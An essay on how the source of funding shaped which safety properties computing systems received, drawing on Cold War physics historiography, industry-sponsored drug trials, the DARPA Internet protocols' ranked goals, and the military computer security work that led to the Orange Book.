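# How the Source of Research Funding Shaped Which Safety Properties Computing Systems Received

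## How a sponsor can shape what a system protects against

Armed forces, civil agencies, medical funders and companies have paid for computing systems since the 1940s and have wanted protection against different things. Defence security officials wanted computers that kept secrets, while banks wanted computers that kept correct accounts. Protecting secrets does not ensure correct accounts, since a clerk with clearance to read every file can still falsify a ledger. Brewer and Nash, in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, called commercial security policies "quite alien" to the military thinking that vendors had built into the security products then on sale.

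Sponsors sometimes determined what a system protected against. In other cases the engineers had already settled on the design, or the hazard left little choice, and the funding did not change the result. It is similarly uncertain how much funders shape AI alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, including when nobody is checking. Companies, charities and governments all pay for that work, and they do not all worry about the same failures.

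### The basic terms

A sponsor is whoever pays for a system or for the research behind it. For a hospital infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a vein at a set rate, the sponsors are the hospital that buys the pump and the agency whose grant paid for its control method. A safety property is something a system must always do or never do so that nobody comes to harm. For example, the pump must never exceed the maximum dose. A safety property becomes a requirement once a sponsor or regulator writes it in a form somebody can check, such as "the pump shall stop within one second of reaching the limit." Verification means checking by test, inspection or proof that the system meets its requirements. The pump's engineers might run ten thousand simulated infusions and count the overdoses.

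Assurance means the grounds for confidence that a protection works, as distinct from the protection itself. If two pumps contain the same dose limiter but only one manufacturer can produce test records, patients are equally safe on either, but the hospital has good reason to trust only one. Robustness means continuing to work correctly despite faults, unusual inputs or attack, as when a pump holds its rate through a power cut. Human control is a designated person's ability to understand, approve, override or stop what the system does, such as a nurse's ability to halt the pump with one button.

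A system's design goals can conflict. For example, a dose limit that no nurse can override strengthens a safety property but weakens human control. Someone has to rank these goals, and a sponsor will tend to rank them by what it fears most.

### Four routes from money or authority to a design

Research grants are the loosest route because they seldom contain a checkable requirement. The funder picks which problems get money, and the money brings students, equipment and conferences, so ten years later some properties have mature methods behind them and others have almost none. Such steering can make a literature misleading even if nobody falsifies a result. Food research offers a measured example. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a study by Fabbri and colleagues of projects sponsored by the food industry, which found that 40% concerned lack of physical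 activity as a cause of ill health and 10% concerned highly processed foods.

A purchase specification is much more direct. The buyer writes down what the system must do, bidders design to that text, and the buyer refuses delivery or payment if the system fails the acceptance test. This works only for a buyer large enough to dictate terms, and it covers only the dangers the buyer thought to write down. The protections can also reach other customers, because vendors usually try to resell a product they built for one demanding buyer.

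Certification is an official finding that a system meets a stated standard, and in some industries nobody may sell or use a product without it. Regulators therefore often decide what funders must pay for. The US Federal Aviation Administration does not buy airliners, but a manufacturer that wants its approval has to pay for the analyses and tests that the rules demand, and airlines and passengers eventually cover the cost. The people who write the rules matter as much as the funders, and they may include engineers from the companies they regulate.

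The last route is market demand and liability. Customers pay extra to prevent failures they notice, such as crashes. They rarely pay to prevent failures they have never seen, and almost never to protect strangers. Liability can fill part of that gap, because a manufacturer that expects to compensate injured people has a reason to spend money on preventing injuries. It has less effect on ordinary software, whose licences commonly disclaim responsibility for damage.

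One property may result from several of these routes in turn. A grant can pay for the method, a procurement office can then demand it, and a regulator can later require it of everybody. This makes it hard to say which payer "caused" the property, and historians of science have argued over a larger version of this problem for almost forty years.

### Did military money redirect science?

In a lecture at MIT, the historian David Kaiser (2020) summarises figures from Paul Forman's 1987 article on American physics between 1940 and 1960. The American budget for basic physics research grew by a factor of 25 over about fifteen years, starting just before the Second World War. Defence-related agencies supplied 96% of the money for academic basic physics in 1949 and 98% in 1954, even though Congress had created a civilian funder, the National Science Foundation, in 1950. Both percentages count the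 Atomic Energy Commission as defence-related; it was nominally civilian but ran the nuclear weapons complex.

Forman argued that money on this scale from this source changed the purpose of physics by drawing physicists towards applied work and techniques that the armed services could use. Those techniques became the starting point for later basic research. In *Defending Cold War Science*, the historian Audra Wolfe recalls Forman's well-known description of this effect as "distorting" and largely agrees. She says that most of the funds came with conditions, even where the patrons did not direct the work closely.

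Three years after Forman, the historian Daniel Kevles examined the same military funding in *Cold war and hot physics* and reached a different conclusion, that sponsors and scientists had shaped the field together. Kevles agreed that defence agencies were the main patrons of American civilian science between 1945 and 1957, but civilian scientists also advised the government on what to buy. From 1951 they had access to the White House through a Science Advisory Committee, and they used that access to help speed up the missile programme. Physics flourished under this arrangement, in high-energy particle physics as well as in the electronics that the services plainly needed. Kevles denied that there had been a true, pure physics for the military to lure anyone away from.

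Forman and Kevles disagree largely because they use different baselines. Forman implicitly compares military-funded physics with the physics a different patron would have bought with the same money. Kevles compares military funding with its absence, and against that baseline almost any funding looks like growth. Both could be right. Forman's comparison is more useful for safety properties, because the open question is whether a different funder would have bought different protection, not whether funded systems get more protection than unfunded ones.

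Later historians have mostly settled on a moderate version of Forman's thesis. Heyck and Kaiser (2010), in *New Perspectives on Science and the Cold War*, conclude that patronage made much research possible without determining what it found. One of their examples is a military-funded project that interviewed Soviet refugees and concluded that the Soviet system was more stable and more popular than American leaders wanted to believe. Another is game theory, which analysts developed to study war and which then became vital to peace studies and even to evolutionary biology. Wolfe warns that histories that trace funding tend to cover only the fields the military cared about, and that they cannot explain why officials believed pure science would help win the Cold War.

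Neither Forman nor Kevles was writing about computer safety, but their positions lead to different predictions about it. If Forman is right, the protections in computing should follow the missions of the early sponsors. Methods for securing the properties the armed forces needed should mature early, methods for other properties should lag, and civilian users should inherit the imbalance. If Kevles is right, the requirement documents should show the influence of the scientists who advised the sponsor. Sponsors should sometimes pay for things they had not thought to want, and a change of sponsor should affect the pace of work more than its direction.

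The early history of military computing gives some support to each. SAGE was a network of radars and digital computers that the US Air Force built in the 1950s to track incoming bombers. On the Computer History Museum's *Paul Edwards* page, Edwards, a historian of Cold War computing, traces its origins to academic scientists and engineers rather than military imperatives, though military funding and world events spurred it on. Rozee (2015) writes in an undergraduate thesis, *The Air Force Goes Digital*, that many in the Air Force distrusted the automated machine, and that a technically less advanced rival called ADIS suited the service's needs and traditions better. This is close to what Kevles's account would predict.

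The project's survival looks more like Forman's story. SAGE grew out of Whirlwind, an MIT computer that began as a flight simulator for the Navy. According to *Three from Whirlwind*, a history by michalbrennek on a personal website, by 1948 the machine was taking roughly a fifth of the Office of Naval Research's research budget with no visible naval use, and the Navy was ready to cancel it. Then the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949. The Air Force convened a committee on air defence, the committee's chairman and Whirlwind's leader proposed the machine as a prototype for a continental warning network, and new money arrived in 1950. The budget figure warrants caution, but in this sequence engineers supplied the idea of a fast digital machine, and a sponsor with a particular enemy in mind decided that it would survive and what it would be for.

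### The best measurement comes from medicine

Historians can argue indefinitely about how funding shaped physics during the Cold War because they have only one case to study. There are thousands of similar drug trials, and most published reports name the funder, so researchers can group the trials by funder and count the outcomes.

The largest such count is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, published in 2017 by Cochrane, an organisation that specialises in systematic reviews of medical evidence. It combined 75 papers, each comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials. Industry-sponsored studies were more likely to report that the product worked, with a risk ratio of 1.27 (95% confidence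 interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of every 100 studies with other sponsors favoured a product, about 63 or 64 of every 100 industry-sponsored ones would. The ratio for favourable overall conclusions was 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51). Conclusions also matched the study's own results less often when industry funded the study, with a ratio of 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98).

The reviewers found no sign that the companies had run sloppy trials. The two sets of studies did not differ on most of the standard checks, such as how investigators assigned patients to groups and whether they followed them up. The industry studies did better on blinding, which means keeping patients or doctors from knowing who received which treatment. The reviewers concluded that there was an industry bias that the usual quality checklists could not explain.

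Part of the explanation is probably the choice of what a trial compares. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared the sponsor's drug with a placebo, another drug from the same company, or a different dose of the same drug. Such a trial can be flawless without showing whether a competitor's drug is better. Similarly, a team can correctly verify that a computing system meets a requirement that leaves out the danger that matters.

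The Cochrane figures have limits. The reviewers rated the evidence on efficacy as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. Only four papers covered harms, the review's closest equivalent to a safety outcome, and the resulting interval, 0.64 to 2.93, is too wide to support a conclusion. The search ended in 2015. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*, the plan for a review of surgical research, lists eleven earlier studies, of which five found an association with sponsorship and six did not. Much safety research in computing is basic science, and *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* points out that researchers know less about the effect of industry money in that area.

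Nobody assigned sponsors to trials at random, and companies may simply be good at picking drugs that work before they pay for a large trial. The review also measures verdicts on finished products, so it bears more on assurance than on which protections the designers included. It is a reason to take sponsor effects seriously, but it doesn't show how large they are in computing.

### Three tests for the cases

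Computing has a small number of documented systems rather than anything like 8,000 comparable trials. Three questions help to show whether funding caused a system's safety property or only coincided with it.

A contract, standard or memorandum that predates the design is good evidence that the sponsor wrote the requirement, but a press release from afterwards is not. Kevles's advisers are the reason for caution, since scientists may have drafted the text that the sponsor signed. It therefore helps to know who drafted a document as well as who signed it.

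The closest available substitute for Forman's comparison is to check whether similar technology came out differently under another sponsor. *Security Policies*, a survey of computer security, has separate sections on the Clark–Wilson model, which comes from business bookkeeping, and on the policy of the BMA, the British doctors' association. This suggests that one technology acquired different rules for different clients. But sponsors also face different dangers, which may explain a difference in design regardless of who pays.

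If a safety property appears soon after a new sponsor arrives, or declines after the sponsor leaves, the funding probably contributed to it. This is harder to judge in the case of Whirlwind, because the Air Force funded it in response to the Soviet bomb, which would have changed what engineers worked on even if the Navy had kept paying.

A "yes" to the authorship question alone shows only that a sponsor recorded a preference. Agreement among all three answers is much stronger evidence of the sponsor's influence, but few cases will offer it. The eight cases that follow are unusually well documented in contracts, published standards, accident investigations and participants' recollections. Such records survive mostly where the money was public or something went badly wrong, so the cases probably under-represent quiet decisions inside companies. They can show how a sponsor's wishes get into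 a design, but not how often this happens.

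## The Internet protocols: survival first, accounting last

Starting in the early 1970s, the US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA (called ARPA until 1971), paid for the design of the Internet's core protocols, the rules that let computers on separate networks exchange data. The department later made the two main protocols, TCP and IP, its standards. David Clark, an MIT computer scientist, joined the work in the mid-1970s and took charge of the architecture in 1981. In *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols*, Clark (1988) ranked the project's goals and attributed the ranking to its military setting. He wrote the paper fifteen years after the first proposal, with some DARPA support, and described the list as "one view" of the original objectives. He may also have been more likely to see a contrast between military and commercial needs because he and David Wilson had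 published a paper on that contrast in computer security a year earlier.

### The ranking

The designers' top-level goal was to connect existing networks so that they could be shared effectively. DARPA already had the ARPANET, which linked large computers at universities and research sites, and was developing a radio network. The designers wanted radio users to reach the ARPANET's computers. They could have designed one new network to do everything, but they thought an Internet that left out existing networks would have little practical use.

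Seven second-level goals defined "effective", in descending order of importance:

1. Communication continues when networks or gateways fail. (Gateways, now called routers, are the machines that pass data from one network to the next.)
2. The Internet supports several types of service.
3. It works over many kinds of network.
4. Different organisations can manage their own parts of it.
5. It is cost effective.
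6. Attaching a new computer takes little effort.
7. The resources that people use are accountable.

Accountability here mainly meant tracking who used how much of the network, as a telephone company does for billing. Clark put it last because people in wartime care less about detailed accounts than about getting whatever equipment is available. He wrote that a different order would have produced an entirely different architecture, and that designers of a mainly commercial network would have reversed the positions of survivability and accountability.

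### Keeping the record at the ends

The designers used "survivability" to mean that if part of the network fails while two computers are exchanging data, the computers should be able to continue once the network finds another path, without starting over.

For a conversation between two computers to continue after part of the network fails, something has to preserve a record of it, such as how many packets (small blocks of data) one side has sent and how many the other has acknowledged. Engineers can keep that record in the switches inside the network, but because a switch may fail, they must copy the record to other switches and keep the copies consistent. This is difficult, and the record is still lost if every switch with a copy fails. The Internet's designers instead kept the record in the two end computers, an approach Clark called "fate-sharing". The record is then lost only if the computer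 using it is lost, and in that case nobody needs it.

Gateways hold no essential information about conversations, so each packet has to carry its full destination address. Each gateway forwards the packet without reference to the ones before it. Engineers call such an independent packet a datagram. The end computers number the data, acknowledge what arrives and resend what doesn't.

Suppose a computer in Boston is sending a file to one in London. It has sent 5,000 bytes in five packets, and London has acknowledged the first 3,000 bytes. The last two packets are lost when a gateway holding them loses power. Boston keeps a copy of everything until London acknowledges it, so when no acknowledgement comes, Boston sends bytes 3,001 to 5,000 again. The first attempts may fail too, because the neighbouring gateways need time to detect the failure and find another route. The packets then go through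 a gateway that has never handled this file and needs only the address on each packet to forward it. The users see a pause before London acknowledges byte 5,000 and the transfer continues.

If the network keeps the record, the gateway accepts the last two packets and confirms them to Boston, which deletes its copies. When the gateway fails, the packets disappear along with its record that London never received them. Unless another switch has an up-to-date copy, the connection breaks, and the file-transfer program has to work out where to resume.

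The chosen design uses more network capacity. A typical packet carried 40 bytes of addressing and control information, so a single keystroke in a remote login travelled as 41 bytes. The sending computer has to resend a lost packet, which may cross several networks a second time. Clark considered a loss of one packet in a hundred quite reasonable and one in ten too many.

Survivability was only one of the reasons for datagrams. Military teleconferencing needed live speech, in which a late packet is worse than a missing one, so a network that always delivered everything in order would have ruined it. Datagrams also require so little of a network that almost any network can carry them. *Brief History of the Internet* (Leiner, Cerf and colleagues, 1997), a history by nine participants including Clark, gives another reason. Robert Kahn, who started the internetworking programme at DARPA, decided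 early on that gateways would keep no information about individual flows of packets, partly to keep the gateways simple.

### What the telephone carriers did instead

Telephone carriers built their public data networks around X.25, a standard from the mid-1970s. Under X.25, a computer places a call before it sends any data. The carrier's network keeps a record of the call until it ends and is responsible for delivering the data complete and in order.

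This made charging much easier. A call has a beginning, an end and two known parties, so a carrier can bill the caller, or a receiver who has agreed to pay. The carrier can also refuse a call when the network is full, and simple equipment can leave error correction to the network. The drawback, as Clark noted, was that nobody could turn off X.25's reliable delivery, so the Internet ran over X.25 networks but could not offer its full range of services there.

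The carriers' choice suited a business that sold one kind of network to paying customers. In his commentary on his paper *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols*, Clark (2013) recalls friends in the telephone industry asking why Internet packets had no fields for locating faults or managing performance. He doubts that the designers had any idea what those fields should have been.

### What the last place cost

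Vinton Cerf and Kahn described accounting as an important function of the gateways in their first paper on the protocols, in 1974. By 1988 the Internet still had few tools for it. A gateway handles every packet separately and has no indication that a thousand of them belong to one file, so it cannot easily charge for the file or limit it.

Internet providers had no calls to bill, so each customer pays for access, small providers pay larger ones, and the largest exchange traffic without payment. Clark wrote that by 2013, providers that had invested heavily in equipment were trying to earn more by inspecting packets and discriminating between kinds of traffic. He called this "violating" the architecture (the quotation marks are his), since the designers had given providers no approved way to do it.

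A more dangerous consequence is that senders can forge their addresses. A packet carries its sender's address as well as its destination, but a gateway needs only the destination to forward it, and the protocol does not require anyone to check the sender's address. An attacker can put a victim's address in the sender field of requests to thousands of servers, which then send their replies to the victim. The attacker is hard to trace because the gateways keep no record of the conversation.

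The low rank of accountability only partly explains this. The design trusts the end computers, and the word "security" does not appear in the 1988 list. Clark found the omission odd when he reread the paper, because its discussion of survivability contains no hint that an enemy might cause the failures. Engineers have since proposed several remedies, including signed source addresses, which would let a network check who sent a packet. None had been widely adopted by 2013, and an ordinary Internet packet still carries no proof of its origin. Providers can discard forged packets before they leave their own networks, but this mostly protects other providers' customers, so it is hard to persuade them to do it.

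### The nuclear-war story

A popular story about the Internet's origin merges two separate projects. In it, the Pentagon wanted a network that would survive a nuclear attack, and the Internet was the result. TIME's *First Nation in Cyberspace* opens with the Defense Department wondering in the mid-1960s how to send orders after such an attack. If the story were true, the effect of the funding would be obvious.

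Paul Baran did work on nuclear survival. He joined RAND, a research organisation with close ties to the Air Force, in 1959. In ETHW's *Oral-History:Paul Baran* (2024), he describes a dangerous balance in which whichever side fired first could destroy the other's ability to retaliate. He proposed a communications network that could withstand the first strike. His aim may have been narrower than the legend suggests. Bellovin (2005), in *Nuclear survivability*, quotes Willis Ware, a RAND manager, who said Baran wanted a minimal one-way link to send the order to launch, but adds that Baran's own view was a bit different.

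The ARPANET had other origins. Leiner and colleagues report that groups at RAND, MIT and Britain's National Physical Laboratory developed packet networks in parallel without knowing of each other's work. Lawrence Roberts, who planned the ARPANET, heard about Baran's work at the 1967 conference where he presented his own plan. The main motive was to let researchers use expensive computers at other sites. Stephen Lukasik, ARPA's director from 1971 to 1974, said in a DARPA interview (2007) that the network had "several rationales", and listed connecting computers and sharing resources, databases and software.

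The ARPANET's first protocol for communication between computers also fits badly with a plan for nuclear war. It relied on the network to deliver every packet, and Leiner and colleagues say that losing one would have halted the protocol.

Some evidence does suggest that nuclear survivability was one of ARPA's aims. In 2011 Lukasik published an article on why ARPA built the network, and notes on it by a reader, gavinmacnabb, list survivable control of US nuclear forces among the aims. Lukasik was ARPA's deputy director when it awarded the main contract in 1968, so his account deserves some weight, although his 2007 answer didn't mention this aim. A contributor to the mailing-list thread *ARPAnet and nuclear survivability* remembers people in the early 1970s describing the network as able to survive "hostile battlefield conditions", and suggests that its leaders may have presented it differently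 to different audiences. That seems the most likely explanation, since an agency director had to justify the budget to the Pentagon, while the engineers were trying to share computers.

Survivability became an explicit goal later, with the Internet protocols, but even these needed changes to suit nuclear command. In the early 1980s engineers tried to adapt them in a project that one participant remembers as the Strategic C3 (command, control and communications) Experiments. In the mailing-list thread *When the words Internet was design to survive a nuclear war appeared*, the participant recalls that the team had to store state information in the network's nodes. Clark and his colleagues had deliberately kept such information out of the gateways.

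### Did the sponsor cause the ranking?

The top-level goal is compatible with a military explanation, even though Clark conceded that a single new network might have survived damage better than a collection of existing ones. In 2003, a reader on a mailing list asked why a military project would make that sacrifice. David Reed, one of the early protocol designers, replied in *Survivability* (Reed 2003) that an isolated network is of little use to an army, whose larger problem is getting its different systems to work together: "Interoperation makes the whole military survivable."

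In the same discussion, Partridge (2003), in *Survivability*, gave practical reasons, after warning that he knew "just enough to say something stupid". The services were trying many kinds of network and did not want to commit to the wrong one. A network chosen today might reach a ship within ten years, stay aboard for another twenty, and have to work with older equipment throughout.

Reed and Partridge show that interconnection served the military, but universities with incompatible computers wanted it too. We therefore can't infer much from the top-level goal about what a civilian sponsor would have funded.

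The evidence on whether the sponsor or the engineers put survival first is mixed. Clark's ranking dates from after the design, so it cannot be taken as the sponsor's original requirement. But there was an earlier military need. Kahn began with the radio network, which had to keep working through jamming and through blackouts in tunnels or behind hills. He was also a DARPA official, so the sponsor and the engineer were the same person, much as Kevles's account of Cold War physics would suggest.

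Comparing sponsors weakens the case that military money produced the datagram design. ARPA had also paid for the ARPANET, where the network was responsible for reliability. CYCLADES, a French civilian research network that Louis Pouzin led in the early 1970s, sent independent packets and left reliability to the end computers. The carriers made the network responsible for reliability in X.25, but they had different problems as well as different customers.

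The best evidence for the sponsor explanation is the timing of research on accounting. Clark wrote in 1988 that researchers were only then studying the problem, as non-military users who cared about it joined the Internet. Twenty years later he drew up a new list of requirements for a research project of the civilian National Science Foundation, with security first and economic viability third. By then the Internet was a commercial system under constant attack, so the change of sponsor can't explain the whole difference.

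The designers' tastes mattered too. Clark remembers that they were proud their design had no equivalent of a telephone call, and in 2013 he still saw resistance to building more general billing into the architecture. Reed thought dividing up costs was a political act rather than an engineering problem, and that anyone who set out to design an accountable network would probably get one that "accounts very well for nothing good."

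Military funding probably did not create that attitude, but it allowed the designers to act on it. DARPA had no customers to bill, so nobody had to solve the accounting problem before the protocols became standards. After that, any change to the basic packet format required cooperation across the whole Internet. Clark's example is the move to IPv6, a new format with longer addresses, which he still described as "really hard" in 2013.

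## Computer security for classified files and for business accounts

In a 1987 paper on computer security, David Clark and David Wilson argued that the armed forces cared mainly about confidentiality (preventing people from reading information they are not cleared to see), while businesses cared mainly about integrity (preventing unauthorised or improper changes to information). By then the US Defense Department had supported research on confidentiality for about twenty years and had turned the results into an official standard, but there was no comparable research programme or standard for integrity.

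### Sharing a computer with people who lack clearance

Early computers ran one job at a time, so a defence agency could protect classified work by locking the machine in a vault and clearing everyone who went in. Time-sharing, which universities developed in the early 1960s with money from ARPA, ended that arrangement. Several people could now use one computer at once from separate terminals, and their programs and data shared its memory.

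Universities had little reason to worry about one user reading another's files. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, recall that even in the late 1980s a time-sharing system at Edinburgh let people choose a four-letter English word as a password and never change it. By contrast, Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the US government's classified communications, said in a 1967 conference speech that programs on a shared machine "must be considered to be hostile". He added that several commercial products stopped a program from writing outside its own part of memory but not from reading there. Manufacturers had presumably met many customers who had lost work to a faulty program but few who worried about a program secretly reading their data.

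That same year a defence contractor proposed selling commercial customers time on a computer that it used for a classified aircraft project, and the Defense Department found that it had no policy on this. It set up a task force under Willis Ware of RAND. In *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (Defense Science Board, 1970), the task force concluded that existing technology could protect a closed system, in which every user had clearance and every terminal was physically guarded, but not an open one, with uncleared users at unguarded terminals. The report remained classified as Confidential until October 1975. Ware wrote in the foreword to its 1979 reissue that civil agencies and industry had generally not had access to it.

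Parts of the Air Force had already asked for what the task force thought impossible. Steven Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* describes the Military Airlift Command, which ran a largely unclassified cargo and passenger service but occasionally had to classify a mission. It wanted uncleared staff and classified missions on the same computers. The Air Force Data Services Center in the Pentagon wanted programmers with Secret clearance to write models on a machine that held Top Secret data. Lipner had worked on these requests at MITRE, a non-profit organisation that advised the Air Force, and later became a manager at the computer maker Digital.

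### What separation cost

In 1972 Roger Schell, an Air Force major with a doctorate in computer science from MIT, commissioned a second panel to propose solutions. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, put the cost of inadequate security at about $100 million a year. This was the extra cost of keeping secrets safe by separation, rather than the value of stolen secrets. Separation meant buying a second computer for classified work, running that work at night with the terminals disconnected, and clearing every user for the most highly classified material on the machine. The panel started from a total of $347 million a year and judged that such practices raised the cost of an average system by around 40%, from a range of 10% to more than 100%. Forty per cent of the total would be $139 million, so the $100 million figure makes sense only if the 40% is a mark-up on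 what shared machines would have cost.

The Air Force could already keep information secret but wanted to spend less doing so. It therefore cared about sharing between people with different clearances, a problem most other computer users did not have.

Anderson's panel thought that patching existing systems was futile. Manufacturers had designed them for what the panel called a "benign environment", in which any violation was an accident. "Tiger teams", hired to break into systems, had succeeded every time. The panel estimated that a knowledgeable attacker could find and exploit a flaw in almost any current system within a month, for less than $3,000. Repairing every known flaw first would raise the cost to about $8,000. The makers and users of one large system had recently spent 10 to 15 person-years on more than 250 such repairs.

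The panel instead proposed a plan that included about $8 million for a prototype of a new kind of system, built around two of Schell's ideas. The first was a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program may do. The panel required that the monitor be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough to analyze and test completely. The second was the security kernel, the software that does this checking. Everything outside the kernel, including the rest of the operating system, could then contain errors or even hostile code without endangering secrets. One commercial operating system that the panel examined had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, while a demonstration kernel that MITRE built for the Air Force had about 1,000.

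### No read up, no write down

A kernel needs rules to enforce. Between 1972 and 1976, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula at MITRE wrote them down as mathematics, with Air Force money. Their model gives a level to every file and to every "subject", meaning a user or a program running on a user's behalf. With Unclassified as 0, Confidential as 1, Secret as 2 and Top Secret as 3, the two main rules are:

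- **No read up.** A subject may read a file only if the subject's level is at least as high as the file's.
- **No write down.** A subject may write to a file only if the file's level is at least as high as the subject's.

Suppose a program copies information from file A to file B. The first rule requires that A's level be no higher than the program's, and the second requires that the program's level be no higher than B's. A's level therefore cannot exceed B's, and information can only stay at its level or move up. (Bell and LaPadula stated the second rule slightly differently, by comparing the files that a subject reads and writes at the same time. Real labels also include compartments, such as the one for nuclear weapons data, which restrict access further.)

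The first rule copies the rule for paper documents. The second guards against a danger that paper documents do not pose. Suppose a colonel with Top Secret clearance receives a program for formatting reports. A spy wrote it, and while it formats the colonel's report it also copies the text into an Unclassified file. Daniel Edwards of the NSA, a member of Anderson's panel, named such a program a Trojan horse. The no-read-up rule alone would allow every step, because the program runs with the colonel's clearance and may read the report, and the spy may read an Unclassified file. The no-write-down rule blocks the copy because a program working at level 3 cannot write to a file at level 0, so nobody has to inspect the program or trust its author.

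Some ordinary office programs soon proved unable to work under the second rule. A print spooler collects documents from all users and sends each one to a queue for a suitable printer. It must run at Top Secret to read Top Secret documents, but then it cannot put an Unclassified memo into an Unclassified queue, because that would be writing down. Designers therefore exempted the spooler and several similar programs, such as those for backup, and called them "trusted subjects". A flaw in an exempt program could leak anything it handled, so the people checking the system had to examine each of these programs as well as the kernel.

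Programs could also pass information without writing to a file. Most shared systems prevent one user from changing a file while another is reading it. A Top Secret Trojan horse could open an Unclassified file to signal a 1 and leave it closed to signal a 0, while an uncleared accomplice kept trying to change the file and recorded when the system blocked the attempt. Lampson, a computer scientist at Xerox, described such "covert channels" in 1973. Engineers found that they could reduce the rate at which these channels leaked information, but could not remove them without making the computer much slower for everyone.

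### Why the sponsors wanted proof

Tiger teams could show that a system was insecure, but Anderson's panel wrote that if a team failed to break in, the system's security was unknown, since the team might have been unskilled. Yet an official in the armed forces had to sign a document approving the system for classified use. Formal verification, or proof that a program satisfies a precise specification, offered that official a better reason to sign. Schell argued that an evaluator with a mathematical model of security would only have to check that the kernel implemented the model, rather than imagine every possible attack.

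Bell and LaPadula's Basic Security Theorem works like a proof by induction. If a system starts in a secure state, and every permitted change from a secure state leads to another secure state, then the system is always secure. The evaluator then needs to check only the starting state and each kind of change.

Real programs were much harder to prove secure. SRI, a research institute in California, began designing a Provably Secure Operating System in 1973. The specification filled 400 pages, and in 1980 the team suggested that the project's initials might stand for "potentially secure operating system". Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, verified 35% to 40% of a kernel and stopped. The Defense Department's contract for a secure network, Autodin II, did not properly define "kernel" or the proofs it required. The parties went to court over the meaning of "formal specification",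 and the department cancelled the network in 1982.

The difficulty of verifying programs is best documented for Gypsy, a set of verification tools from the University of Texas at Austin. Specialists used these tools to complete a proof for a program of more than 4,000 lines, verifying about 2 to 6 lines per person per working day. Fewer than 200 people in the world could do such work. The main kernel of Honeywell's Secure Communications Processor (SCOMP), a small computer that the Air Force and ARPA had helped to fund, had about 10,000 lines. At the Gypsy rate and 220 working days a year, one person would have needed between 8 and 23 years to verify it.

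### The Air Force stops paying

The military was not a single sponsor. Schell's largest project, Guardian, was to rebuild Multics, a time-sharing system from MIT and Honeywell, around a security kernel. He had raised money for it from the Air Force, ARPA and Honeywell. Some senior Air Force executives thought that industry would solve any problem worth solving, and headquarters never fully supported the project. Funding collapsed in 1976, and work on the Multics kernel stopped early in the design phase. MacKenzie and Pottinger suggest that the executives may also not have seen why their service should pay to solve a problem that the whole Defense Department shared.

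Anderson's panel complained in 1972 that ARPA's researchers followed whatever interested them, without a coherent plan for the Air Force's problem. But ARPA kept the field going. Stephen Walker, who managed its computer security research, found money for at least four secure operating systems, including SCOMP. The NSA was already paying for SRI's work, but people with NSA grants could not publicly name it as their funder, so the acknowledgements in old papers omit some of the funding that shaped the field.

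In 1980 Walker, by then in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, proposed that a new centre for evaluating secure computers belong to the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, pounded the desk and threatened to go to the President to prevent it. The centre went to the NSA, with Schell as its deputy director. The Bureau might well have written a different standard, since its customers included departments with few classified files. But the centre's criteria grew out of drafts by MITRE staff who had worked on the Air Force projects, and the Bureau had also relied on MITRE's work, so which agency ran the centre may have mattered less than who was available to staff it.

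### The Orange Book

The centre published its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book for the colour of its cover, in 1983, and the Department of Defense (1985) reissued them as a mandatory standard. The document set out what manufacturers should build into commercial products, "with particular emphasis on preventing the disclosure of data". The government would test the products that companies chose to submit and give each one a class, and would no longer design secure computers itself.

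Each higher class required more protection and more assurance. Lipner gives the number of evaluations the centre completed at each class, including repeat evaluations of new versions of the same product.

| Class | Main requirements, added to those of the class below | Evaluations, 1984–98 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users log in and can restrict access to their own files | 1 |
| C2 | Control down to the individual user, a log of security events, no leftover data in reused storage | 32 |
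| B1 | Classification labels, with no read up and no write down | 28 |
| B2 | A formal model of the security policy, a structured design, a search for covert channels | 6 |
| B3 | A small, tamper-resistant core and a convincing argument that its specification fits the model | 5 |
| A1 | Formal verification that the design specification fits the model | 4 |

A class D also existed, for systems that met none of these standards.

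Even A1 did not require anyone to verify the program itself. Early drafts had included a class A2, which required proof down to the source code, but the Gypsy figures show why it was cut to a few speculative pages on what might lie "beyond A1". Experts disagreed about whether a proof of the design alone was worth having. Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore, who built one of the leading automatic theorem provers, called the practice a "travesty of mathematical proof", especially when one team wrote the code and another independently wrote the specification. Peter Neumann of SRI defended it, arguing that by the time anyone finished a complete proof, the manufacturer would be selling a version three or four releases later, and that proofs about code were irrelevant if the specification was wrong.

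Experience partly supported Boyer and Moore's view. At the System Development Corporation, a contractor that worked on several of these projects, the programmers got ahead of the mathematicians, the code drifted away from the specification, and the mathematicians ended up deriving the specification from the code. The company later did better on Blacker, a set of devices for securing a defence network, by making the mathematicians review the programmers' documents and code. Blacker took seven years from the start of development to its A1 rating in 1991.

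### Few customers at the top

The centre expected manufacturers to get their existing products rated C2, add labels for B1, and then move on to the serious work at B2 and above. Its staff called B1 "training wheels". But most manufacturers stopped at C2 or B1, which account for 60 of the 76 evaluations in the table.

SCOMP was the first computer to reach A1. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original version and never broke even on it. When the company planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that A1 would add at most 5% to the market available at B3, so Honeywell did no more formal verification.

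Digital's kernel for its popular VAX computers got further before it failed. The company conceived the project in 1981 and kept the development machine in a locked cage inside a locked laboratory so that no one could plant hostile code. By late 1989 customers were testing a kernel of almost 50,000 statements, and its developers thought it could earn an A1 rating. But it ran on ageing hardware, did not support Ethernet, and shared one computer among many users just as offices were moving to workstations. The State Department's export controls would probably have obstructed sales even to NATO allies. Lipner, who had sat on Anderson's panel and reviewed the Orange Book, was the manager responsible at Digital. He cancelled the product in 1990 because he did not think enough people would buy it.

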